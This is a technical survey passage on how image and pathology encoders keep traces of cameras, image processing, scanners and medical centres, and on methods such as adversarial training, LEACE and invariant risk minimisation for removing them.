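The team could not randomly assign cameras to existing photographs, so it used other controls. It collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with camera records and split them so that no photographer's pictures appeared in both the training and test sets. It also blanked out the central 95% of each picture so that the probe could not infer the camera from the subject. The probe still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% of the time with some, compared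 with 11% for guessing among nine manufacturers. Its accuracy stayed below 20% with some label-trained encoders and did not pass 30% with any self-supervised encoder. Scores were higher on complete pictures, which suggests that people photograph different subjects with different cameras.

All these tests compare the probes with chance rather than with an untrained network, so the scores don't show how much of this information the encoders keep because of their training. The differences between encoders are more informative because all 47 received the same images.

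### When a trace changes the answer

Whether a trace gets used depends on the system built on top of the encoder, because the encoder doesn't classify anything itself. In a nearest-neighbour test, Ramos and colleagues varied which stored pictures had the same processing as the picture to be classified. Stojnić and colleagues later adopted this test.

A simple example shows why the arrangement matters. Suppose the closest stored picture of the correct class is at distance 0.30, the closest of a wrong class is at 0.35, and a difference in JPEG settings adds 0.10 to any distance.

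| Stored pictures with the same JPEG setting as the test picture | Distance to correct class | Distance to wrong class | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.35 | Right |
| None | 0.40 | 0.45 | Right |
| Correct class only | 0.30 | 0.45 | Right |
| Wrong classes only | 0.40 | 0.35 | Wrong |

The second row resembles a standard robustness test, in which all the test pictures differ from the stored ones in the same way. The trace adds the same amount to every distance, which leaves the answer unchanged. It affects the answer only in the last row, where the processing is correlated with the class.

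The real encoders behaved much like this. Accuracy usually fell only slightly when every stored picture had a different setting from the test picture, or when the stored pictures had random settings. When only the correct class or only the wrong classes shared the test picture's setting, the effect was large for some encoders, especially caption-trained ones. JPEG settings mattered most, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly made no significant difference. An encoder can therefore pass the standard test and still fail when processing and content are correlated.

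To test the effect of the camera, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone from 2018 or later and once with a digital camera from 2014 or earlier. Each encoder had to match one photograph to its partner among pictures of other things. Every encoder did worse when those other pictures came from the same type of camera as the photograph being matched. Accuracy could drop from nearly 100% to below 85%. The two types of camera differ in lenses, sensors and software, and the test doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

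The Flickr photographs showed the same influence. For one version of CLIP, 70% of a picture's ten nearest neighbours were taken with the same type of camera, compared with 53% for a vision transformer trained on labels. These pictures were not masked, so similar subjects may account for part of the difference.

### Why caption-trained encoders keep more

Ramos and colleagues suspected that augmentation had weakened the traces in the self-supervised encoders. Self-supervised training usually applies heavy random changes to the colour and sharpness of images, while caption training usually doesn't. To test this, Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style encoder on about 15 million captioned pictures, with and without random recolouring, greyscale conversion and blurring.

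Augmentation greatly reduced both the probes' accuracy on processing and the effect of processing on classification. Its effect on camera traces was smaller and less consistent. Starting from an already trained encoder gave similar results. This is good evidence that augmentation matters, but augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because some caption-trained encoders, such as Google's SigLIP, encode relatively little about JPEG settings even when trained without heavy augmentation.

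### Hospitals in chest X-rays

Medical researchers had found the same problem years earlier. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai in New York. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray were a strong clue, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital system.

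This shows that the X-rays contain the information, but not that a network trained to detect pneumonia keeps it. An experiment by Zech and colleagues provides better evidence. They trained pneumonia networks on equal numbers of patients from NIH and Mount Sinai, and varied how many patients from each had pneumonia. The table gives each network's AUROC on new patients from those two hospital systems and on patients from a third, in Indiana.

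| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUROC, same hospital systems | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the networks did better at the hospitals they were trained on but tended to do worse in Indiana, evidently because they had used the hospital as a shortcut.

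Zech and colleagues also found a real example of the inverting scanner. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency-department X-rays from its inpatient X-rays with 100% accuracy. The two departments used different manufacturers' machines, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours, so air appeared white. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images themselves.

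### The robustness index

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue that a laboratory has stained and scanned. Laboratories differ in their stains, procedures and scanners, so the slides from each medical centre have a characteristic look. Many developers now train large encoders called pathology foundation models on these slides, usually without diagnostic labels, for other researchers to build on.

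de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced a robustness index to measure whether tissue type or medical centre does more to determine which images have similar representations. For each image patch, they found the 50 nearest neighbours. They then divided the number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre, with both counts added up over all patches.

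Suppose a patch has these ten nearest neighbours:

| Cancer type | Centre | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 4 |
| Same | Different | 2 |
| Different | Same | 3 |
| Different | Different | 1 |

Six neighbours have the same cancer type and seven come from the same centre, so the index is 6/7, or 0.86. A value below 1 means the centre has more influence than cancer type does on which patches are close together.

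The audit covered ten models and 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five centres. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. An encoder that sorted these patches perfectly by cancer type and ignored the centre would score about 4, because roughly a quarter of each patch's neighbours would come from its own centre by chance. UNI scored 0.88, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, worse than its predecessor Phikon at 0.84.

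A linear probe on Phikon-v2 identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%, although the five cancers came from five different organs. The centre also influenced mistakes. De Jong and colleagues examined cases where a nearest-neighbour classifier confused breast and colon cancer. More than 95% of Phikon-v2's closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the patch, compared with the one in five expected if the encoder had ignored the centre.

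### Where pathology models stand now

In the worked example, the four neighbours that match on both cancer type and centre pull the index towards 1, although they give no evidence about which property matters more. With 44 of them instead of 4, the index would be 46/47, or 0.98. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) corrects this in a larger benchmark, PathoROB. Its index is the share of neighbours matching on the biological class among those that match on exactly one property. In the example this is 2/(2 + 3), or 0.40, however many neighbours match on both. The new index runs from 0 to 1, so its values are not comparable with the old ones.

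The PathoROB benchmark covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Kömen and colleagues found weaknesses in all 20 models they tested. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that the models' scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and cites a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the amount of training data. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute whose staff helped build PathoROB, reports that probes identified the hospital an image came from with 88% to 98% accuracy. It also describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

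Developers have since tried to raise the index. Fine-tuning increased it from 0.72 to 0.87 on average across ten models in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), and to around 0.9 for many models in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026).

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that the newer index also has a weakness. A patch has no effect on the score if all of its nearest neighbours match it on both properties. On Camelyon, a collection of tumour and normal tissue, this excluded more than half of the patches for every pathology model. The index used only the 11 nearest neighbours, while the first neighbour that matched on exactly one property was typically around 149th.

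Grisi and colleagues therefore search outwards from each patch until they have found five patches with the same diagnosis from other centres, at average distance d₁, and five with a different diagnosis from the same centre, at average distance d₂. The patch's margin is

(d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁).

If d₁ is 0.2 and d₂ is 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A negative margin means that patches from the same centre with the wrong diagnosis are closer than patches from other centres with the right one.

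They calculated margins for 20 pathology models and for DINOv2-B, a self-supervised encoder trained on ordinary pictures. The table gives some of the Camelyon results. Its accuracies come from nearest-neighbour probes and weight each class equally.

| Model | Tumour or normal | Centre | Index | Median margin | Patches with margin of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.81 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
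| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.66 | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.52 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.11 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.02 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.01 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (ordinary pictures) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.56 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

The probes identified the centre from every model with at least 91% accuracy, but the models differ in how much the centre affects the distances between patches. CONCH and Hibou-L are equally good at separating tumour from normal tissue, but Hibou-L places nearly every patch closer to patches from the same centre with a different diagnosis than to patches from other centres with the same diagnosis. Even Virchow2 does this for about one patch in eight.

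Across the 20 pathology models, higher centre accuracy went with lower margins (rank correlation −0.94). Some of this correlation is expected, because the nearest-neighbour probe and the margin both depend on which patches are close together. A linear probe could predict the centre equally well from two models with very different margins.

Grisi and colleagues also tested whether the margin predicts how much accuracy a classifier loses when the centre is correlated with the diagnosis in its training data. They trained linear classifiers on data in which this correlation was increasingly strong. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy. On centres that were in the training data, the rank correlation between margin and retained performance was 0.88 to 0.93 across three collections of tissue images. On new centres, it was 0.64 to 0.85.

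The models' ranking was similar in all three collections, but the margins depended on the task. In two of the collections, nearly every model had a positive median margin. In a separate test on prostate biopsies, four models that represent whole slides all had negative median margins when distinguishing six grades of disease. A low or high score on one task therefore does not guarantee a similar score on another.

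### What deeper layers do with position and size

Other research suggests there may be a reason why networks extract some of the properties their labels leave out. In 2016, neuroscientists found that an object's position, size and pose were easier to read from a late stage of the macaque visual system than from earlier stages. A network trained to categorise objects showed the same pattern, and its top hidden layer gave the best readings of every property they tested. In the test pictures, position, size and pose were random and the backgrounds were unrelated to the category. The information was already in the image, and the deeper layers made it easier for a linear probe to read.

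Later studies have found this in other networks, though not for every property. *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object location representations in the human brain* reports that information about location emerges in networks trained to categorise objects but not to locate them. In *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks* (2021), a network processed each picture in four steps. Probes for properties unrelated to the category were right 65.2% of the time after the first step and 84.9% after the last, so the network was extracting these properties rather than filtering them out. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* describes units in networks' top layers that respond to orientation but not to complex objects. *Prune and distill* (2022), however, reports that information about several simpler features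 was greatest in the early layers of the image network VGG-16.

Position and size may be keys in the same sense as in the inverting scanner example, since knowing where an object is and how large it appears can help a network recognise it. This explanation fits camera and JPEG traces less well, because they provide little help in interpreting the shapes in a picture.

### Three explanations for the traces

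Models may keep these traces because they helped to predict the answer during training. Stojnić and colleagues tied JPEG settings to ImageNet classes and showed that traces can arise this way. This could also partly explain the strong traces in caption-trained encoders, because cameras on the web are correlated with subjects, and therefore with captions. But most pathology models were pretrained without diagnoses, so they can't have learned the centre as a shortcut to the diagnosis at that stage. The centre could still have helped them to predict other things, such as the kind of tissue in the rest of an image.

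Another explanation is that the training rewards a network for telling images apart. In contrastive training, a common form of self-supervision, the network is given an altered crop of an image and has to find another altered crop of the same image among many candidates. Picking one out of 4,096 candidates takes 12 bits of information. If the candidates come in equal numbers from 32 medical centres, recognising the centre narrows them to 128, which supplies 5 of those bits. Most pathology models use a related method called DINO, which also rewards features that two crops of an image share, though it doesn't involve choosing among candidates. The crops share their centre's characteristic stain unless augmentation changes it too much.

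This would explain why pathology training often makes traces of the medical centre more prominent. DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary pictures, has a higher robustness index on Camelyon than 12 of the 20 pathology models. But for photographs, self-supervised encoders had the weakest traces, so the result depends on which differences the augmentation hides as well as on the objective.

The simplest explanation is that nothing in training removed these traces. DINOv2-B's training did not require information about medical centres, yet a probe could identify the centre from its representations with 91.2% accuracy. Stains change the colour of a whole image, and an encoder that represents colour will preserve much of that change. This explains well why the trace is present, but not why the centre outweighs the diagnosis for almost every patch in a model like Hibou-L. Something in that model's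 training must have made the centre more prominent.

Comparing finished models can't identify what that was, because they differ in data, size, augmentation and objective. For example, *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) compared eight pathology models on 621 slides from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. It measured how tightly slides from the same hospital clustered together, on a scale where values near 0 mean that the two hospitals overlap and values near 1 mean that they are well separated. The caption-trained models KEEP and CONCH were among the least affected, with KEEP at 0.028. But PLIP, which was also caption-trained, using images and text from Twitter, was the most affected, at 0.686. Caption training is therefore associated with strong traces in photographs but with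 both the weakest and the strongest traces in pathology, which suggests that the particular images and captions matter more than the method.

The augmentation experiment on the CLIP-style encoder isolates a cause, but its result fits all three explanations. Random recolouring and blurring weaken any correlation between the traces and the captions, make the traces less useful for telling pictures apart, and train the network to give the same output when the traces change. A more decisive test would train a contrastive pathology model with every batch of candidates drawn from a single centre. Recognising the centre would then no longer help the model match crops, but nothing would train the model to ignore it. If the centre became much less prominent than in a model trained on mixed batches, the reward for telling images apart would be the likely reason that models keep these traces.

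## Training networks to ignore their input conditions

A developer who finds traces of the scanner or hospital in a network can try to train them away. Doing so also tests explanations of why the traces are there. If they remain only because ordinary training doesn't penalize them, adding a penalty should remove them without making the network's answers much worse. If the network relies on the same features for its answers, removing the traces should make the answers worse.

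### Invariant representations and invariant outputs

A network's output can be invariant to a condition even if its representation isn't, as when a unit copies the scanner's mark but has outgoing weights of zero. An invariant representation is a stronger requirement because it guarantees an invariant output, which is computed from it. It matters most when other people will build new classifiers on the representation, or when the condition is private. A diagnostic tool that nobody builds on needs only an invariant output.

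Invariance can mean that a patient's result stays the same on another scanner, or that results have the same distribution at two hospitals. Most of the methods below try to match distributions, or at least averages, because that doesn't require scanning anyone twice. The two meanings conflict when the hospitals treat different patients. If one hospital has a larger share of ill patients, a perfect diagnosis still won't change when a patient moves to another scanner, but positive diagnoses will be more common at that hospital.

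### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training adds a second classifier, the adversary, that tries to identify the condition from the representation. The encoder learns to make it fail. Each training step works as follows:

1. The encoder computes the representation Z of an input.
2. A task classifier predicts the answer from Z, with loss L_task, and the adversary predicts the condition from Z, with loss L_adv.
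3. The training algorithm adjusts the adversary's weights to lower L_adv.
4. It adjusts the encoder and the task classifier to lower L_task − λL_adv, where λ sets how much hiding the condition counts.

Gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015, combines the last two steps. It places a layer between the encoder and the adversary that leaves activations unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies gradients by −λ in the backward pass. If raising an activation would help the adversary, the reversed gradient makes the encoder lower it.

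Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested how much information adversarial training removes. They trained recurrent networks on Twitter messages to predict either the sentiment of an emoji or whether the message mentioned another user. The attribute to hide was the writer's gender, age group or race. An earlier project had estimated race from the writer's location and words. They balanced the data so that the attribute was independent of the answer and a random guess at the attribute would be right 50% of the time.

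After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture as the adversary. For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy had fallen to 49.0%, but the attacker reached 56.0% on the same data and 59.7% on messages not used in the adversarial training.

| Task | Attribute | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, adversary | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, adversary |
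|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training therefore removed some of the information, reducing the attacker's margin over guessing by between about a sixth (for gender) and nearly three fifths (for race in the sentiment task). It also lowered task accuracy by two or three points in three of the four cases.

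Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8% for sentiment and race, but with ten, the network could not learn the main task. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed the attribute completely.

### Why an adversary at chance proves little

An adversary's loss gives only a lower bound on the information in the representation. In bits,

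I(Z;C) ≥ H(C) − L_adv.

For a balanced yes-or-no condition, H(C) is 1 bit. An adversary that always outputs 50% has a loss of 1 bit, so the bound is 0, even if another classifier could predict the condition perfectly. The encoder can produce this result by removing the information or by encoding it in a way that the current adversary fails to decode.

An adversary's accuracy can average 50% even when the representation still reveals the input condition. Suppose the representation is a single number sC, where the condition C is +1 or −1 and the encoder controls s. The adversary controls a and guesses that C has the same sign as a × sC, so it is right when a and s have the same sign. If the adversary follows the gradient to increase a × s and the encoder follows it to decrease a × s, each step adds a small multiple of s to a and subtracts the same multiple of a from s. The pair (a, s) then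 circles around zero without reaching it. The adversary is right for half of each circle and wrong for the other half, so its accuracy averages 50%. But s is almost never zero, so a new classifier trained on the frozen encoder would be right every time.

The accuracy of Elazar and Goldberg's adversary did fluctuate around 50%, but they didn't establish whether this kind of circling caused the leak. They did rule out the possibility that the encoder had learned to conceal the attribute only in its training messages, because attackers also recovered it from those, with 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy. Part of the leak may have come from rare words, which receive few updates in training. Messages that the attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than messages they disagreed on. However, when the researchers combined parts of a leaky network with parts of a better-guarded one,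 the recurrent layer contributed more to the leak than the word vectors did.

### Erasing directions

Another approach leaves the encoder alone and deletes information from its finished representations. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, do this with iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the condition from the representations.
2. Remove the part of every representation that lies along the classifier's weight vector, so that the classifier gives every input the same score.
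3. Train a new linear classifier on what remains, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

A linear classifier with weight vector w can predict the condition from a representation x using the score w·x. If w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the score is 2. Subtracting 2w from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0. Removing one direction is rarely enough because other directions may also reveal the condition.

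Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of their method to word vectors to hide whether a word had male or female associations. A linear classifier's accuracy dropped from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, chose the directions that varied most closely with gender instead of training a series of classifiers, and needed to remove only two to bring a linear classifier's accuracy down to 50.2%. The vectors matched human judgements of word similarity as well as before or slightly better, but this method didn't remove nonlinear information either.

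*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, shows that the input condition is linearly erased from a network's representations if and only if they have the same mean under every condition. Linear erasure means that no linear classifier can predict the condition with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The result holds for all convex losses, including cross-entropy and squared error.

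The proof in one direction uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's mean. If all groups have the same mean, the classifier therefore does no better than a constant guess. For the other direction, take two equally common groups with means μ₀ and μ₁. At the constant guess of 50%, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the classifier's weights is ¼(μ₀ − μ₁). If the means differ, moving the weights slightly in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss.

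LEACE makes the mean representation the same for every condition while changing the representations as little as possible in average squared distance. It rescales the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, removes the directions that covary with the condition, and then undoes the rescaling. Suppose one unit measures the brightness of the tissue plus an offset of +1 or −1 from the scanner, and a second unit measures brightness alone. Only the first unit's mean depends on the scanner, but deleting that unit would also delete its information about brightness. LEACE instead subtracts the difference between the two units from the first, which removes the offset and keeps the brightness.

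A nonlinear probe can still distinguish input conditions when their mean activations are equal. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be −1 or +1 with one scanner, and −3 or +3 with another, so both means are 0. The activation itself gives an AUROC of 0.5 for telling the scanners apart. Its square is always 1 for the first scanner and 9 for the second, so a probe that squares it gets an AUROC of 1.0. If the activations instead follow normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 3, the squaring probe still gets 0.80.

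Accuracy would be misleading here, as in the inverting scanner example, because a linear rule that predicts the second scanner whenever the activation exceeds 2 is right 75% of the time.

A nonlinear layer can also make the scanner linearly readable again. ReLU turns the activations into 0 or 1 for the first scanner and 0 or 3 for the second, with means of 0.5 and 1.5. For this reason, *LEACE* also proposes concept scrubbing, which repeats the erasure at every layer.

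### The cost of full invariance

Even a perfect method of removal can damage the main task. Suppose 10% of patients at hospital A have a disease and 50% at hospital B, and the representation has exactly the same distribution at both. Any classifier built on it must then diagnose the same share of patients as ill at both hospitals. Call this share r. At least |r − 0.1| of the patients at A and |r − 0.5| of those at B must receive the wrong diagnosis, so

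error at A + error at B ≥ |r − 0.1| + |r − 0.5| ≥ 0.4.

The classifier could diagnose everyone correctly at A and miss 40 of every 100 patients at B, or make 20 errors per 100 patients at each, but the two error rates must add up to at least 40%. Because the argument uses only the diagnoses, it applies even if the representations differ, as long as the share of positive diagnoses must be the same at both.

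This extends to partial invariance. Suppose the best possible classifier identifies the hospital from the representation with accuracy q, given equal numbers of patients from each. The shares of positive diagnoses at the two hospitals can then differ by at most 2q − 1, so the two error rates must sum to at least 0.4 − (2q − 1). Error-free diagnosis therefore requires q to be at least 70%. A correct diagnosis is enough by itself to identify the hospital with 70% accuracy, since guessing B for ill patients and A for healthy ones is right for 50% of patients at B and 90% at A.

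Zhao and colleagues (2019) proved a bound of this kind in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*. It says that the two error rates sum to at least

½(d_Y − d_Z)²,

provided d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. Here d_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the hospitals' distributions of diagnoses, and d_Z is the same distance between their distributions of representations. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the example, d_Y is about 0.38 and d_Z is 0, which gives a minimum of about 7%. The direct argument gives the stronger figure here, but both show that matching the representations too closely forces errors when the prevalences differ.

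This exposes a weakness in the usual argument for adversarial training. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard theorem behind that argument. The error at a new hospital is at most the sum of three terms: the error at the old hospital, a measure of how easily the two hospitals' representations can be told apart, and the lowest combined error a single classifier can achieve at both. Adversarial training reduces the second term. In the prevalence example, full invariance would reduce the second term to 0 but raise the third to at least 0.4.

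One solution is to require the same distribution at both hospitals only among patients with the same diagnosis. A representation that contains only the diagnosis meets this requirement. LEACE has a different goal, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two conflict. Suppose a linear score averages m₁ for ill patients and m₀ for healthy ones at either hospital. Its overall average is 0.1m₁ + 0.9m₀ at A and 0.5m₁ + 0.5m₀ at B. LEACE requires these averages to be equal, which is possible only if m₁ = m₀, and then the score no longer separates ill from healthy patients on average.

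To see what LEACE does instead, take a representation with one unit for the diagnosis (0 or 1) and one for the hospital. With equal numbers of patients from each hospital, LEACE sets the second unit to a constant and shifts the first:

| Patients | First unit before | First unit after |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, hospital A | 0 | 0.2 |
| Ill, hospital A | 1 | 1.2 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 0 | −0.2 |
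| Ill, hospital B | 1 | 0.8 |

The average is now 0.3 at both hospitals, so a linear probe for the hospital fails. But anyone who knows a patient is healthy can still identify the hospital by checking whether the value is 0.2 or −0.2.

In real chest X-rays, He and colleagues found this kind of leak. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which was strongly associated with the diagnosis. After LEACE, an attacker who had only the representations could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, even though across all patients the attacker did worse than someone who knew only the diagnosis. An alternative method from He and colleagues erases differences in means separately within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost under LEACE, without allowing much more leakage within diagnoses.

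### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019, doesn't try to match representations between hospitals. It looks for a representation on which the same classifier is the best one at every hospital. In the practical version, training minimises

Σ [R_e(1) + λ(dR_e/dw)²],

where the sum runs over hospitals, R_e(w) is the average loss at hospital e when all the network's outputs are multiplied by w, and the slope dR_e/dw is measured at w = 1. If the slope isn't zero, that hospital would be better served by stronger or weaker outputs.

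Suppose the diagnosis and a scanner mark are each coded as +1 or −1, and half the patients at each hospital are ill. The mark agrees with the diagnosis for 90% of patients at one hospital and 60% at the other. If the loss is half the squared error, the best prediction from the mark across both hospitals is 0.5 times the mark's value. The slopes are −0.15 at the first hospital and +0.15 at the second, because predictions would improve at the first if the network relied on the mark more, and at the second if it relied on the mark less. These nonzero slopes produce a penalty, which discourages the network from using the mark. For a bright patch that agrees with the diagnosis for 80% of patients at both hospitals, the best multiplier is 0.6 at each, so the slopes are zero and there is no penalty.

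This objective discourages shortcuts, but it does not require the network to remove information about the hospital. A scanner's serial number affects the penalty only if it affects the output. The objective can even favour keeping information about the hospital. Suppose the prevalence is 10% at A and 50% at B, as before, and that 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones have a symptom. A patient with the symptom then has a 31% chance of being ill at A and an 80% chance at B. No single prediction from the symptom is best at both hospitals, but a classifier that also uses the hospital can make the right prediction at each.

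*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that, on standard image benchmarks, carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as invariant risk minimisation and other methods designed to cope with new conditions.

### Recent results in pathology and ageing research

Pathology offers some of the best evidence that reducing traces can improve performance on the main task. The two 2026 fine-tuning studies that raised the robustness index also measured the models' performance afterwards. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, the average score on 63 slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations and grading tumours, rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and all ten models improved. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and nine of the ten models improved.

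The fine-tuning also changed how Phikon-v2's representations of the Camelyon tissue images clustered. On a scale where 0 is a chance match and 1 a perfect one, the clusters' match with the medical centres fell from 0.46 to 0.01, while their match with whether the tissue contained a tumour rose from 0.00 to 0.67. The fine-tuning data included none of these centres, so the effect generalised beyond the hospitals in that data.

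That study doesn't describe its training method, as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out. The contrastive study used a public dataset in which researchers had prepared neighbouring slices of the same tissue with 13 stains and scanned each on seven scanners. At each training step, the model received images of 900 tissue locations under one combination of stain and scanner and had to match each one to the same location among 900 images under another combination.

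All the candidates share a stain and scanner, so recognising them can't help the model find the correct match. That match also looks different from the original, which trains the model to ignore the difference. The method both removes the reward for recognising the scanner and rewards ignoring it, so its success can't show which change mattered more.

All seven models in the contrastive study improved on average at predicting gene activity and at 38 slide-level classification tasks, but confidence estimates became less accurate in four of them. On one classification test drawn from the Cancer Genome Atlas, scores also fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5.0 points on average. In this atlas, each code for where a tissue sample came from belongs to one institution and one type of cancer, so the models may have lost only a shortcut, but the study couldn't rule out that they lost useful biological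 information. Testing the same models on the same cancers from hospitals outside the atlas would help settle this.

Both studies measured robustness mainly by which images had similar representations. Their results show that the centre became less prominent, but not that a classifier could no longer identify it.

Paul and colleagues trained networks to predict the age of mice from gene activity while an adversary was trained to identify the sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform and the study that the data came from. To keep the adversary strong, they updated it five times for every two updates of the encoder against it. The adversary did worse as training went on, but a fresh linear probe could still recover considerable information about these attributes. The probe's accuracy mostly fell as they increased the adversary's weight, though not steadily.

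With the adversary, the average error in age prediction varied less between held-out datasets, but another measure of fit did not improve consistently. In a dataset with several tissues, moderate adversarial pressure made the errors more even across tissues, while strong pressure made them less even, probably because it removed useful information about age.

### Why the information stays

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, tested the removal of sensitive attributes on a wider range of tasks, which makes it easier to compare explanations. They tried an adversary and an information penalty, which limits how much information the representation contains about the attribute and about the whole input. They then trained a new attacker to predict the attribute from the last hidden layer. The table gives accuracies in per cent for four of their datasets.

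| Task (attribute to hide) | Task, no removal | Task, adversary | Task, penalty | Attribute, guessing | Attribute, no removal | Attribute, adversary | Attribute, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face (race) | 90.4 | 90.2 | 88.2 | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Gender from a face (identity) | 98.8 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 10.6 |
| Indoor or outdoor (type of scene) | 91.4 | 90.8 | 89.8 | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
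| Identity from a face (same photograph) | 77.3 | 52.0 | 29.6 | 68.5 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 82.0 |

Some information survives because the adversary is too weak to remove it. In the indoor-outdoor task, the type of scene could still be recovered 12.6% of the time after adversarial training. The information penalty reduced this to 2.3% and lowered task accuracy by only 1.6 points, so most of what the adversary had missed was evidently not needed for the task. Knowing whether a scene is indoors could by itself nearly double the accuracy of guessing its type, so the penalty may have left little information beyond the answer.

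An attacker can also be too weak to find the information that remains. Song and Shmatikov trained an extra network to convert the hidden representations into ones resembling those of a model trained to recognise the attribute. This raised the attacker's accuracy at predicting race from 53.3% to 59.4%, close to the 62.2% without removal. The conversion used only the hidden representation of each new face, so the information about that face was already there and the first attacker had missed it.

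In the identity task, by contrast, the information seems to be hard to separate from what the task needs. The attribute was whether two faces came from the same photograph, a fact about how the images were produced. The adversary reduced the attacker almost to guessing, but the network's accuracy at recognising people fell by 25 points. Lighting and other cues in a photograph may have helped the network recognise the people in it, and the adversary may also have destroyed facial features that it couldn't separate from those cues.

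Some entanglement may arise inside the network. In *Deep Concept Removal*, Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) trained networks on handwritten digits with striped backgrounds, where the angle of the stripes indicated the digit, and tested them on digits without stripes. In a network that narrowed sharply towards the end, test accuracy was 84% with an adversary on the last hidden layer and about 98% with another added on the widest layer. They suggest that narrowing mixes the stripes with useful features, so that removing the stripes afterwards does more damage.

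Earlier layers can also keep information that is removed at the last layer. Song and Shmatikov placed a strong adversary on the last layer of a network that recognised gender, which lowered its accuracy by less than one point. They then used its third layer as the starting point for a network that identified people, which was still 5.6 points more accurate than one trained from scratch. The same adversary on the first layer reduced accuracy on gender by 45 points. At half the strength, it reduced accuracy by only 1.7 points, and starting from the gender network then gave almost no advantage in identifying people. A large loss of accuracy at one setting therefore does not prove that the task needs the information.

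Sometimes a network can't be trained to remove an attribute because the attribute doesn't vary in the training data. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, so no adversary could have learned to detect race from them. On test faces of four races, attackers still recovered race from these classifiers with 61% to 62% accuracy, about as well as from a classifier trained on all four.

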